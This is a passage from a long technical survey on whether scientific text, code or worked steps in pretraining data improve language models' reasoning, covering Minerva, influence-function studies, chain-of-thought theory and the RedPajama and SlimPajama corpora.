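| 8 billion | 164 billion | 1.5 → 14.1 | 4.1 → 16.2 | 1.5 → 7.7 | 22.0 → 35.6 |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 4.4 → 27.6 | 33.0 → 52.4 | 5.9 → 12.9 | 39.1 → 53.9 |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 8.8 → 33.6 | 56.5 → 58.8 | 7.1 → 17.6 | 58.7 → 63.9 |

On MATH, the smallest Minerva model improved from about 75 correct answers to about 705, outscoring a PaLM model more than 60 times its size. These were record scores in 2022, although the best models have since come close to the maximum.

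Minerva has no control trained on the same amount of ordinary text, so some of the improvement could come from the additional training alone. This is a reasonable worry for the 8-billion-parameter model, which trained on 164 billion extra tokens, but much less so for the largest model, which trained on 26 billion. Taylor and colleagues put PaLM's original corpus at 300 billion tokens or more, so the largest model's extra data added less than a tenth. A tenth more web text would be very unlikely to nearly quadruple the score on MATH, so the mathematical data very probably caused most of that gain.

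On the school word problems of GSM8K, the largest Minerva gained only 2.3 points, or some 25 to 30 questions, and part of that may be luck. PaLM with 540 billion parameters also beat the middle-sized Minerva there, by 56.5% to 52.4%, so a large general model did better than a smaller one with extra mathematical training. On MATH, however, even the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM.

The largest model's small gain on GSM8K is more likely due to the type of problem than to the model's short training. The same 26 billion tokens were enough to raise its MATH score greatly. GSM8K uses everyday English and basic arithmetic, while MATH uses LaTeX and expects the solver to know facts such as the formula for a geometric series. A model that has seen few formulas will fail on MATH even if it can follow a chain of steps. Part of Minerva's gain then comes from familiarity with the notation and methods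 of mathematics. The undergraduate problems fit this explanation, because they are also technical and the gain on them did not shrink as the models grew.

The smaller models did improve on GSM8K, by 12 and 19 points, and notation can hardly explain gains that large. Scientific text seems to have given them some of the reasoning ability that the largest PaLM already had from its original training. This supports the first section's claim about efficiency and counts against the strict claim. According to Taylor and colleagues, half of PaLM's corpus was social media conversations, but the largest PaLM solved more than half of GSM8K. So a model can learn to reason in several steps about everyday quantities without special training on scientific papers, although PaLM's data did include code.

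In a smaller experiment, Lewkowycz and colleagues compared this kind of pretraining with direct training on solutions. Training the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on the worked solutions in the MATH training set raised its score from 1.5% to at most 5.6%. The same training did not improve the 8-billion-parameter Minerva, which started at 14.1% and ended between 12.9% and 13.4%. The researchers infer that training on solutions helps less when the earlier text is good and varied. The comparison is uneven because it sets a few thousand solutions against 164 billion tokens, and Minerva's web pages may already have contained many worked solutions.

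### Majority voting

Minerva's best-known scores are higher than those in the table because they come from many attempts at each problem. The model writes several solutions with some randomness, and a program picks the most common final answer. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and four of ten solutions end in 7 while the other six end in 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 14. The vote gives 7 even though most of the solutions are wrong. The method works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so the errors rarely agree.

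Voting, which takes the most common answer among several sampled solutions, raised the largest Minerva's score from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH with 64 solutions per problem, and from 58.8% to 78.5% on GSM8K with 40. On GSM8K, 16 solutions were enough to reach 97% of the accuracy obtained with much larger numbers. Choosing the solution to which the model gave the highest probability was less accurate. On MATH, the 62-billion model scored 23.8% this way, compared with 42.0% for voting and 26.5% for a single attempt without randomness.

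Voting adds nothing to what the model has learned, so comparing Minerva's 50.3% on MATH with PaLM's 8.8% overstates the effect of the training data. The fair comparison is between single attempts, where Minerva scored 33.6% and PaLM 8.8%. On GSM8K, both models can be compared with voting, because another team had already measured the largest PaLM with 40 solutions per problem. PaLM scored 74.4%, so Minerva's lead was 4.1 points, slightly more than with single attempts.

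### Did Minerva memorise the answers?

Because mathematical web pages may include the test problems, Lewkowycz and colleagues made three checks for memorisation on MATH.

The Minerva researchers first searched the training data for test problems. They took the 100 problements that the 62-billion-parameter model answered correctly with the most confidence, and looked for similar passages in the mathematical web pages using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much two texts share the same word sequences. Many of the closest matches came from homework-help sites, but the researchers read them and found none of the problems. They acknowledge that some MATH problems are on the web and conclude that their filters removed these. The search covered only 2% of the test and did not include PaLM's original training data.

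They also rewrote 20 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved and asked it for 64 new solutions to each version. In one original, Jenny makes twice as many free throws at each practice as at the one before, and 48 at the fifth, so she made 3 at the first. The lightest rewording changes the free throws to three-pointers. In another version, the number triples each time and reaches 54 at the third practice, so the answer is 6. Neither small changes of wording nor new numbers made the model clearly less accurate.

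Minerva's accuracy did fall somewhat when the researchers changed a problem's whole setting, for instance to Roger serving aces at tennis practice, or changed both the setting and the numbers. They don't read this as clear evidence of memorisation, because the new versions may be harder. Some decline was also likely because they had chosen only problems that the model got right in their original form. With 20 problems, the experiment can rule out wholesale memorisation but not a modest amount.

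The third check compared the model's solutions with the official ones. Only 160 of the 5,000 test problems had even one close copy among 256 attempts, and the copies were mostly short solutions, which leave little room to differ. Removing the attempts that resembled the official solutions barely changed the accuracy of the vote.

Minerva's results on Poland's national mathematics exam are stronger evidence than the three checks, because the exam was held in May 2022 and Google had collected the web pages in its training data that January. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 57%, which was the average score of Polish students the year before, and the largest model scored 65%. Minerva might have seen similar questions from earlier years, as Polish students do, but it could not have memorized the answers to this exam.

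A correct final answer can also rest on bad reasoning. The researchers read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 MATH problems and found faulty reasoning behind about 8% of the correct answers, and behind 30% at the highest level of difficulty. In another sample, the task was to count the numbers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. Four of the 226 numbers are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. The model instead cubed 25 and 250, made a meaningless calculation that happened to give 4, and so also answered 222. Such errors are too rare to explain Minerva's gains, but its scores on the hardest problems somewhat overstate how well it reasons.

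### What neither model can separate

The Galactica and Minerva teams both found that training on large amounts of scientific and mathematical text was associated with much better scores on technical problems. Google's comparison is strong evidence that the text caused the improvement, but neither team can say which part of the text was responsible.

Minerva's scientific text was half papers and half web pages, and Lewkowycz and colleagues report no model trained on only one of them. A paper on arXiv reports new results to specialists, while a homework-help page takes a student through one exercise. The web pages look more like the test problems and could have produced most of the gain. Galactica's corpus has a much larger share of papers, but it also includes about a billion tokens from question-and-answer sites, as well as textbooks and Khan Academy lessons. Later researchers have tested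 papers and web mathematics separately, and others have built open replacements for Minerva's data.

Code complicates the picture further, because Google had already trained PaLM on code, and Galactica's training included about four passes over 7 billion tokens of it. Code may have taught both models to work in steps, while scientific text added the knowledge and notation they needed to do so on technical problems. Testing this would require giving Minerva's training to a version of PaLM that had never seen code, and neither team ran an experiment like that. Still, the new dataset Google used for Minerva had no code component, so more code can't be the reason for Minerva's improvement.

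Supporters of the code hypothesis can also cite a third model in Google's results, OpenAI's davinci-002, which scored 19.1% on MATH. That is more than twice the score of the largest PaLM and close to Galactica's 20.4%. The model is probably the text-davinci-002 of the previous section, a descendant of a code model. Its undisclosed training data may also have included a lot of mathematics, so the score is weak evidence that code helped. But it does show that a model without a specially built scientific corpus could come close to Galactica's result.

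The effects of subject matter and worked steps are the hardest to separate, as they are with the exercise corpus of Hendrycks and colleagues. Galactica trained on thousands of solved problems that its developers had prepared, and Minerva on whatever solutions its web pages contained. Taylor and colleagues admit that they did not separate the effect of their prompts from that of the scientific corpus. For tests like MATH, however, they thought "the current bottleneck is the availability of high quality step-by-step datasets", not a shortage of papers.

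## The view that worked steps matter more than the subject

Galactica's developers thought that research papers leave out too many steps to teach a model to reason, so they added worked examples. A third view extends this idea to text on any subject. On this view, models learn to reason from passages that show how one step leads to the next, and code and scientific writing help only to the extent that they contain such passages.

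This view would explain several of the earlier results. Programs and solved exercises have little subject matter in common, but both set out procedures. Minerva may have learned more from the homework help among its web pages than from papers. Wei and colleagues found that steps improve accuracy only when they come before the answer, and a model can learn this order most directly from text that follows it. If the view is right, code alone should also help less than code with explanations, because a program doesn't show its intermediate results. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attributes the gains in its experiments to structured reasoning text rather than pure code.

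### Tracing an answer back to training documents

One way to test the view is to find out which training documents affect a model's answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. The exact method would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare, but nobody can afford that for millions of documents. An influence function approximates the result from the finished model:

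influence of document *x* = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(*x*)

L(*x*) is the model's prediction error on the document, and its gradient ∇L(*x*) is the direction of parameter change that increases that error fastest. Training moves the parameters the other way, hence the minus sign. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, and it accounts for how sharply each parameter change would raise the error on the rest of the data. ∇f is the direction of parameter change that raises the answer's probability. The score is positive if training on the document makes the answer more probable. A score of 1 means that the answer's log-probability rises by 1, so the answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable. Ruis and colleagues then divided each score by the answer's information content to compare long answers with short ones.

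They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Ranking all of that data for a single question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. Twenty of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other twenty were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The models wrote out their steps and could solve at least 80% of questions of each type.

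H is too large to calculate, so the researchers approximated it and left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's post-training data and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

### Influence on facts and on reasoning

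For the factual questions, the researchers found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the reasoning questions, they found it there for only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's. The arithmetic questions are the best evidence that the models were not looking up answers. For 13 of the 20, the sample contained the answer to at least one step, but in documents outside the top 500. The slope and equation questions are weaker evidence, because the researchers found only three such answers when they searched part of the sample.

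The researchers also measured how strongly the scores of all 5 million documents correlated between pairs of questions. In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions. A document that helped the model with one pair of points therefore tended to help with other points too. Similar wording doesn't explain this, because a control question that stated the slope and then asked for it had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions. The evidence from linear equations was weaker. Only 34 of their 190 pairs correlated more strongly than the best match with a question of another kind, compared with 138 of 190 slope pairs in the same model. The researchers attribute most of the pattern for equations to superficial similarity.

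Many of the influential documents showed a method. One worksheet on the order of operations, which solves 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 by writing 6 + 24 and then 30, was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For the slope questions, the top documents included a JavaScript function that calculates (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) and an exam question with the same formula. Documents explaining how to find a slope, in code or mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

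These results support a slightly different claim from the one about worked steps, because the worksheet carries out its method but the function and the formula only state one. The influence was also specific to each method. Documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic. The experiment is good evidence that a model learns to calculate slopes from texts about slopes, but it does not show that worked steps on one subject improve reasoning on another. Ruis and colleagues leave that question open.

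Individual documents influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones, and their influence varied less between questions. The researchers conclude that a model draws on a broader set of documents when it reasons. Reasoning may instead depend on rare documents that the sample missed, but the researchers think this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. The findings also call for caution because the two models' scores hardly correlated (0.02 on average), even for identical questions. The researchers suggest that the larger model may rely on more abstract connections, but much of each ranking may also be noise.

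### Code among the influential documents

The sources of these documents also support the code view. Among the 50 documents that most influenced reasoning, pages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, many about programming, appeared at 50 times their normal rate for the smaller model and 62 times for the larger one. Among documents ranked 5,000 to 50,000, other code appeared at about twice its normal rate for reasoning and half its normal rate for factual questions. Papers from arXiv were also overrepresented, as was a collection of mathematics and trivia, although that collection ranked about as highly for factual questions.

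Supporters of worked steps can claim the same evidence, because a good StackExchange answer typically combines code with an explanation, and StackExchange was far more overrepresented than other code. However, the figures don't prove a benefit for either side, because the same sources were equally overrepresented at the bottom of the ranking, among the documents that made the model's answer less probable. Code and StackExchange were also overrepresented for the control questions, which need no reasoning. So code strongly affects how these models answer such questions, but the rankings cannot show whether it improves reasoning overall.

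### Why intermediate steps help

Writing out steps gives a model no new information, so it is not obvious why its answers should improve. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that the improvement comes from which things appear together in the training text. Encyclopedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages about France describe the climate of Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital therefore does better if it first writes "Paris".

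The same argument works with probabilities. Let A be heavy rain, B a high river and C a cancelled ferry. Some documents mention the rain and the river, others mention the river and the ferry, and none mentions the rain and the ferry. Suppose that it rains heavily on half of all days. The river is high on 80% of those days and on 20% of the rest. The ferry stops on 90% of days with a high river and on 10% of other days. The chance of a cancellation after heavy rain is:

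P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The model has never seen A with C. Prystawski and colleagues found that when models in this position answer directly, they use C's overall frequency, which is 0.50 here. If the model first writes down the state of the river, it can use two relationships it has learned. Over many attempts it writes "high" about 80% of the time, and its average estimate is 0.74.

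They also prove a version of this for a chain of variables in which the model is trained only on neighbouring pairs, assuming a training objective that pulls every estimate towards a uniform guess. For two distant variables, the direct estimate is the uniform guess. The estimate through the intermediate variables is a weighted average of the true value, with weight λ, and the uniform guess, with weight 1 − λ. Its squared error is therefore (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate, or 4% as large if λ is 0.8.

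To test the idea, they built ten artificial networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influence one another, and trained a small model on a million samples from each. They made sure that 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same sample, and tested the models on those pairs. The benefit of steps depended on what each training sample contained:

| Variables in each sample | Effect of intermediate steps |
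|---|---|
| A cluster that influence one another | Clear improvement |
| A cluster taken from a different network | Models learned few reliable links to combine |
| Nearly all variables | No substantial improvement |

With the right clusters, models that chose their own intermediate variables did about as well as models given the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables did not help. Direct answers were already almost perfect for related pairs that had appeared together in training.

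Steps therefore help only when things that strongly affect one another appear together in the training text, and these clusters overlap so that a chain connects the question to the answer. The question and the answer must rarely appear together, or the model can learn the link directly. The steps must also capture the whole connection. If rain can also stop the ferry by flooding the road to the dock, a chain that mentions only the river gives the wrong probability. When these conditions hold, steps can greatly reduce the training a model needs. A model trained on complete samples, including the tested pairs, needed over three times as much training to do as well without steps.

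This supports the claim that the subject doesn't matter, because an encyclopedia could meet the condition as well as a textbook or a program. It gives less support to the claim that models need worked steps, because the models produced useful steps after training on samples that listed facts in random order and contained no solutions. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that their variables are much simpler than the concepts in real text, where many steps are abstract.

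### Facts, links and worked chains

Language models show a similar gap. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4o and three smaller models learned invented facts in post-training. With a chain of thought, they could combine two of the facts to answer new questions. Without one, they did no better than chance, although they could recall each fact separately. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a related weakness when the facts are in the prompt. Models gave a person's birth year almost perfectly when the text stated it. When they had to link two statements without writing the link down, even the best models, with 8 billion parameters, were right only about half the time. Written steps are not always enough. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports inconsistent results with a chain of thought when a fact had never appeared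 in the same position in training.

A model may therefore need both separate facts and practice in combining them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared the two under a fixed budget in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026). Their models had to follow two to four relationships from one person to another. Every relationship appeared on its own in the training data, but only some appeared in worked chains. On questions that used relationships missing from the chains, a mixture of single facts and worked chains beat either kind alone in every setting they showed.

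They then trained a model with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of worked solutions and general mathematical web text, varying the share of each. Both sources are mathematics, so this comes close to separating the effect of worked steps from that of the subject. With 20% worked solutions, the model's average error in predicting the text of GSM8K solutions fell from 1.785 to 1.608. At 50%, almost all of that gain was gone. With only worked solutions, the error rose to 7.513, probably because the model had read the same 277 million tokens about 36 times. The test did not measure whether the model reached correct answers, and some of the gain may come from learning the style of such solutions. Other teams have studied whether reasoning traces help more in pretraining or in post-training.

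*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models did better on two common-sense tests, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, when they first trained on abstract, generated data with no ordinary subject. Neither test requires long chains of steps, so the result supports the view only indirectly.

### Does accuracy just follow frequency?

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that models reason, because they may simply do well on combinations they have seen often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three open models whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. They counted how often numbers appeared in it and gave the models sums and conversions between units of time. The performance gap is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth. These are the results for the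 largest model, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, with eight sample questions in the prompt:

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Performance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9 | 74.6 |
| Addition | 89.6 | 16.3 |
| Addition with "#" in place of "plus" | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Hours to minutes | 36.3 | 74.6 |
| Decades to years | 99.6 | 0.0 |

The researchers ranked the first number in each arithmetic problem by its frequency, and for unit conversions they ranked the number together with its unit. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers was very large, even though the "rare" numbers still appeared millions of times. With two sample questions, accuracy on problems starting with 23 and problems starting with 24 differed by more than 20 points. The gap disappeared when converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. A model can evidently learn a simple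 rule that works for any number.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Frequent numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are often also easier to multiply, which could explain part of the gap. The models also had to answer directly, so they could not work out 23 × 18 by writing 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 8 = 184 and then adding them to get 414. According to Prystawski and colleagues, such direct answers should depend on what the model has seen together in training. The experiment did not test whether models can combine steps they know.

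Recent experiments show that how often a name appears in the training data has a causal effect on a model's answers, but that training can largely overcome it. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, small models chose the name they had seen more often, which would be France. Later they favoured the name in a particular position in the question, and finally, if the data contained enough examples of the task, they chose the correct answer. When the researchers made all names about equally frequent, the first phase weakened and the models learned the task sooner. The bias towards frequent names shrank but did not disappear completely. Open models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the same phases in the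 same order, although not every model and task showed all of them.

Word frequencies also matter outside arithmetic. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on different corpora and found that models scored higher on a benchmark when its word frequencies were closer to those of their training corpus. Their tests mostly covered general knowledge, common sense and reading, so they provide little evidence about reasoning in several steps.

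On word problems that do need several steps, the evidence for the sceptical view is weaker than it first appeared. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions, found lower accuracy across 25 models, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Larger numbers are rarer in training data, so frequency may still affect accuracy, but they are also longer and harder to calculate with.

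Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested whether the order of steps in pretraining data matters apart from their frequency. They pretrained small models on chains of rewrites in an artificial language, where a rule might expand `b` into `dff` or contract `dff` back into `b`. In some training data, one contraction tended to follow another. The control data had about as many contractions, but scattered among the expansions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for reducing a long string to a target symbol, without checking whether each step was valid. Models that had seen sustained runs of contractions learned valid shortcuts, such as going from `bae` straight to `a` instead of through `bc`. The control model learned far fewer, about as many as a model that had seen contractions less often. Seeing the steps one after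 another therefore mattered more than how often they appeared, at least in a language with 20 symbols. The researchers also found such shortcuts in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model whose pretraining they did not control.

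## RedPajama and other open training corpora

Outside researchers had no good way to test any of these views in 2022. Testing them requires training a model, changing the data mixture and training again, and the developers of the strongest models had not released their data. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) complained in *LLaMA* that most models relied on data that was "either not publicly available or undocumented", with labels as vague as "Social media conversations". *OLMo* (2024), which describes a model that the Allen Institute for AI released with its data, notes that this secrecy made it hard to study how training data affects what models can do.

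*The Pile* (2021), from the research group EleutherAI, describes a large open corpus of 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. After weighting, biomedical papers make up 14.4% of it, arXiv papers 9.0% and GitHub 7.6%. But according to Touvron and colleagues, no model trained on public data could compete with Chinchilla or the middle-sized PaLM. An experiment with these weaker models might have found no effect of code simply because none of them reasoned well.

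### LLaMA's recipe and RedPajama's purpose

In February 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta introduced LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. They trained models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on public data only, and the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. They listed the seven sources of their training data and the share of each, but did not release the corpus.

With one attempt per question, the largest LLaMA model solved 50.9% of GSM8K and 10.6% of MATH, while the Minerva model of similar size solved 52.4% and 27.6%. Only 4.5% of LLaMA's training tokens came from GitHub and 2.5% from arXiv, so a general mixture with a little code and scientific text was enough to nearly match Minerva on school word problems (GSM8K), but not on competition problems (MATH). The two models differ in many other ways, but these results fit the explanation that much of Minerva's gain came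 from familiarity with mathematical notation and methods.

In April 2023, Together AI and several partners, including research groups at Stanford and ETH Zurich, released RedPajama-V1, a reproduction of LLaMA's training data with about 1.2 trillion tokens. Meta allowed only non-commercial research with LLaMA and the models derived from it, and Together AI wanted an open equivalent for commercial use and a more transparent process for researchers. It chose its seven sources because Meta had used them, not to test whether code or research papers enable models to reason.

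### The seven sources

Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, describe how they rebuilt each source from Meta's one-paragraph descriptions and where they had to guess.

The largest source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Meta had used five snapshots of it without saying which, so Weber and colleagues took one from each year from 2019 to 2023. They ran the snapshots through CCNet, which removes duplicates and sorts pages into three groups by how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts their text, and discarded the least predictable group. They then trained a classifier on 300,000 pages that Wikipedia cites, so that it could recognise similar pages, and dropped every page that scored below 0.25. They chose this threshold to make the result about as large as Meta's.

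The "ordinary text" in RedPajama is therefore far from a random sample of the web and probably contains more careful explanation than most pages. If a fixed-budget test replaces some of this text with code, the code has to be more useful to show a gain than it would if it replaced unfiltered pages. The second web source, C4, needed no further work because a cleaned version was already public.

The GitHub source comes from a public copy on Google's BigQuery service. Weber and colleagues kept only projects under the MIT, BSD or Apache licences, which let others reuse the code with few conditions. They also removed files with any of these properties:

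- a line longer than 1,000 characters, or an average line longer than 100
- fewer than a quarter of the characters being letters or digits
- fewer than 1.5 letters per token
- a file extension that was not on their list

Very long lines and strings of symbols usually mean that a file holds data or machine-generated code. The list of file extensions matters more for the hypothesis. It covers the main programming languages, along with Markdown and LaTeX files, which mostly contain documentation and prose, but it leaves out Jupyter notebooks, which alternate code, explanation and printed results. RedPajama's GitHub source therefore probably consists mostly of pure code, with some documentation, and it lacks the files most likely to show a program's intermediate results.

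For arXiv, the team downloaded the LaTeX source of papers and removed preambles, comments and bibliographies. They also expanded each paper's own abbreviations. If a paper defines `\R` as shorthand for the real numbers, the definition replaces every `\R` in the text. Meta had taken most of this procedure from Minerva. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, shows papers on graph theory, nanowire strain sensors and the gas in galaxies. Few of these papers are likely to resemble GSM8K exercises.

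StackExchange supplied only 20 billion tokens, but it may matter more for reasoning than its size suggests, since Ruis and colleagues found its pages heavily overrepresented among the documents that influenced reasoning answers. Weber and colleagues kept the 28 largest sites, paired each question with its answers and put the highest-scoring answers first. Removing GitHub from RedPajama therefore removes most of the pure code but leaves much of the code mixed with prose, such as that on StackExchange.

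The Wikipedia text came from a copy dated 20 March 2023, in 20 languages. The books came from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain works, and from Books3, a collection in the Pile. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Books3 as torrented books, some of them still in copyright. Weber and colleagues took it down over copyright, and Hugging Face now marks the whole books source as defunct. That source held 26 billion tokens, about 2% of the corpus, so losing it hardly changes the share of code, but anyone who downloads RedPajama today gets slightly different data than its first users did. The Pile also went offline after criticism of Books3. Its replacement is the Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Common Pile v0.1* as 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text.

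### Size and share

Together AI's comparison lists 59 billion GitHub tokens in RedPajama against an estimated 100 billion in LLaMA's data, and 28 billion arXiv tokens against an estimated 33 billion. The GitHub figures don't show that LLaMA trained on much more code, because a source's size does not determine its share of training.

Touvron and colleagues report each source's share of the training tokens and the number of passes over it during training. The size of a source is its share times the total number of training tokens, divided by the number of passes. GitHub supplied 4.5% of the 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 63 billion, in 0.64 of a pass, so the full source had about 63 ÷ 0.64 = 98 billion tokens, which is close to Together AI's estimate. The table below shows the same calculation for every source, with token counts in billions.

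| Source | Share of LLaMA's training | Tokens seen | Passes | Size in LLaMA | Size in RedPajama | Share of RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67.0% | 938 | 1.10 | 853 | 878 | 72.6% |
| C4 | 15.0% | 210 | 1.06 | 198 | 175 | 14.5% |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 63 | 0.64 | 98 | 59 | 4.9% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 63 | 2.45 | 26 | 24 | 2.0% |
| Books | 4.5% | 63 | 2.23 | 28 | 26 | 2.1% |
| arXiv | 2.5% | 35 | 1.06 | 33 | 28 | 2.3% |
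| StackExchange | 2.0% | 28 | 1.03 | 27 | 20 | 1.7% |

The largest LLaMA models trained on less than two-thirds of the code that Meta had collected. One pass over RedPajama gives a model 59 billion tokens of code, almost as many as LLaMA's 63 billion, and code makes up a slightly larger share of its training. Wikipedia makes up less than half the share it had in LLaMA's training, because it is about the same size in both corpora but LLaMA trained on it nearly two and a half times.

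The Pile's developers also repeated some sources. The Pile has 95 GiB of code from GitHub and 90 GiB of biomedical papers from PubMed Central, but one full pass over it includes the papers twice and the code once, so the papers have almost double the code's share. An experiment on mixtures therefore has to report how many tokens the model trained on from each source, and preferably how often it repeated them, since a model probably learns less from the tenth pass over a file than from the first.

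### What RedPajama's makers tested

RedPajama's developers never removed the code or the papers to measure the effect. Their first experiment compared a model trained on the whole corpus with Pythia-7B, which EleutherAI had trained on 300 billion tokens of the whole Pile. Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) reports the results. The two models had the same architecture and tokenizer, and after 300 billion tokens the RedPajama model was of comparable quality. After 440 billion, it scored 0.416 on Stanford's HELM benchmark, against 0.400 for Pythia. Together AI concluded that RedPajama was better, but by then its model had trained on nearly 50% more data than Pythia.

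At equal budgets, the Pile and RedPajama did about equally well, although research papers and their abstracts make up about 26% of the Pile and arXiv makes up only 2.3% of RedPajama. This suggests that a larger share of papers did not improve the general performance of a model of this size. But none of the 16 tests in the average is a mathematics benchmark, so the comparison is only weak evidence about multi-step reasoning.

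Weber and colleagues then trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to test how well they had reproduced LLaMA's data. The larger one scored 4.1 points below LLaMA's 7-billion model on the same evaluation. They attribute the gap partly to the supercomputer, whose older chips required a less stable number format and a lower learning rate, and partly to guesses about the data. Two models of equal size, with nominally the same mixture and about a trillion tokens each, can therefore differ by four points for reasons unrelated to the share of code. Comparisons between finished models from different developers are at least this uncertain.

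In the paper's ablations, Weber and colleagues trained 468-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, mostly web text filtered in different ways, and scored them on tests of skills such as reading, common sense and school science. They varied only the web text, not the amount of code or the number of scientific papers.

### Removing one source

RedPajama was still useful for such tests because it labels every document with its source, such as `github` or `arxiv`, so a researcher can remove a source with one line of code. The GitHub files also list their programming language and path, so a researcher can separate programs from documentation. In a run of 300 billion tokens with RedPajama's natural mixture, a test that keeps the total fixed would replace about 15 billion GitHub tokens with web text.

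Duplicates complicate this, because if a document appears in two sources, removing one source leaves a copy in the other. RedPajama's makers looked for duplicates only within each source, as Meta had. *SlimPajama* (2023) describes a version of the corpus from which the chip company Cerebras removed duplicates within and between sources. Cerebras counted two documents as duplicates if at least 80% of the distinct text fragments in the pair occurred in both. For example, two documents with 1,000 distinct fragments each that share 900 have 1,100 between them, an overlap of 82%, so one is removed. Cerebras also dropped documents with fewer than 200 characters, except books and code. Together, these steps shrank the corpus from 1.21 trillion to 627 billion tokens.

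The losses were very uneven, according to Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SlimPajama-DC*:

| Source | Duplicate text | Share of RedPajama | Share of SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 63.8% | 72.6% | 52.2% |
| C4 | 6.9% | 14.4% | 26.7% |
| GitHub | 46.2% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| arXiv | 0.1% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| StackExchange | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

Nearly half of RedPajama's code consisted of copies, probably because programmers often paste whole libraries into their projects. SlimPajama, a cleaned and deduplicated version of RedPajama, has twice the share of arXiv text even though it adds no papers. Training on SlimPajama instead of RedPajama therefore gives a model cleaner text and, for the same number of tokens, twice as much text from research papers. If the model reasons better, either change could be the reason.

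Shen and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on different mixtures of SlimPajama data, using 330 billion tokens for each model. In the table, "web" means SlimPajama's Common Crawl text. The scores are average accuracies on two overlapping sets of tests, which mostly cover common sense, reading and general knowledge.

| Mixture | Four tests | Twelve tests |
|---|---|---|
| Web only | 38.5 | 57.3 |
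| 9.1% GitHub, the rest web | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| 24.2% GitHub, the rest web | 38.5 | 57.3 |
| 24.2% Wikipedia, the rest web | 37.6 | 55.4 |

Replacing almost a quarter of the web text with code made almost no difference, while using Wikipedia instead made the model slightly worse. The code result is a little surprising, because SlimPajama has only about 33 billion tokens of code. The model must therefore have been trained on the same code about 2.4 times, and losing 80 billion tokens of fresh web text did no visible harm. These results help little with the question of multi-step reasoning, because the tests don't include GSM8K or MATH, and every model scored between 25.7% and 27.0% on the broad MMLU exam, where guessing gets 25%.

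Shen and colleagues also found that the model with the most code had the lowest training loss, meaning it predicted its own training text best. Code is probably more repetitive than prose and so easier to predict. The model with the highest loss, trained on a different web corpus, had the best average scores, so training loss is a poor guide for choosing a mixture. Aryabumi and colleagues later used a version of SlimPajama without its code to test the effect of replacing ordinary text with code.

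### A web-only successor and two mathematical corpora

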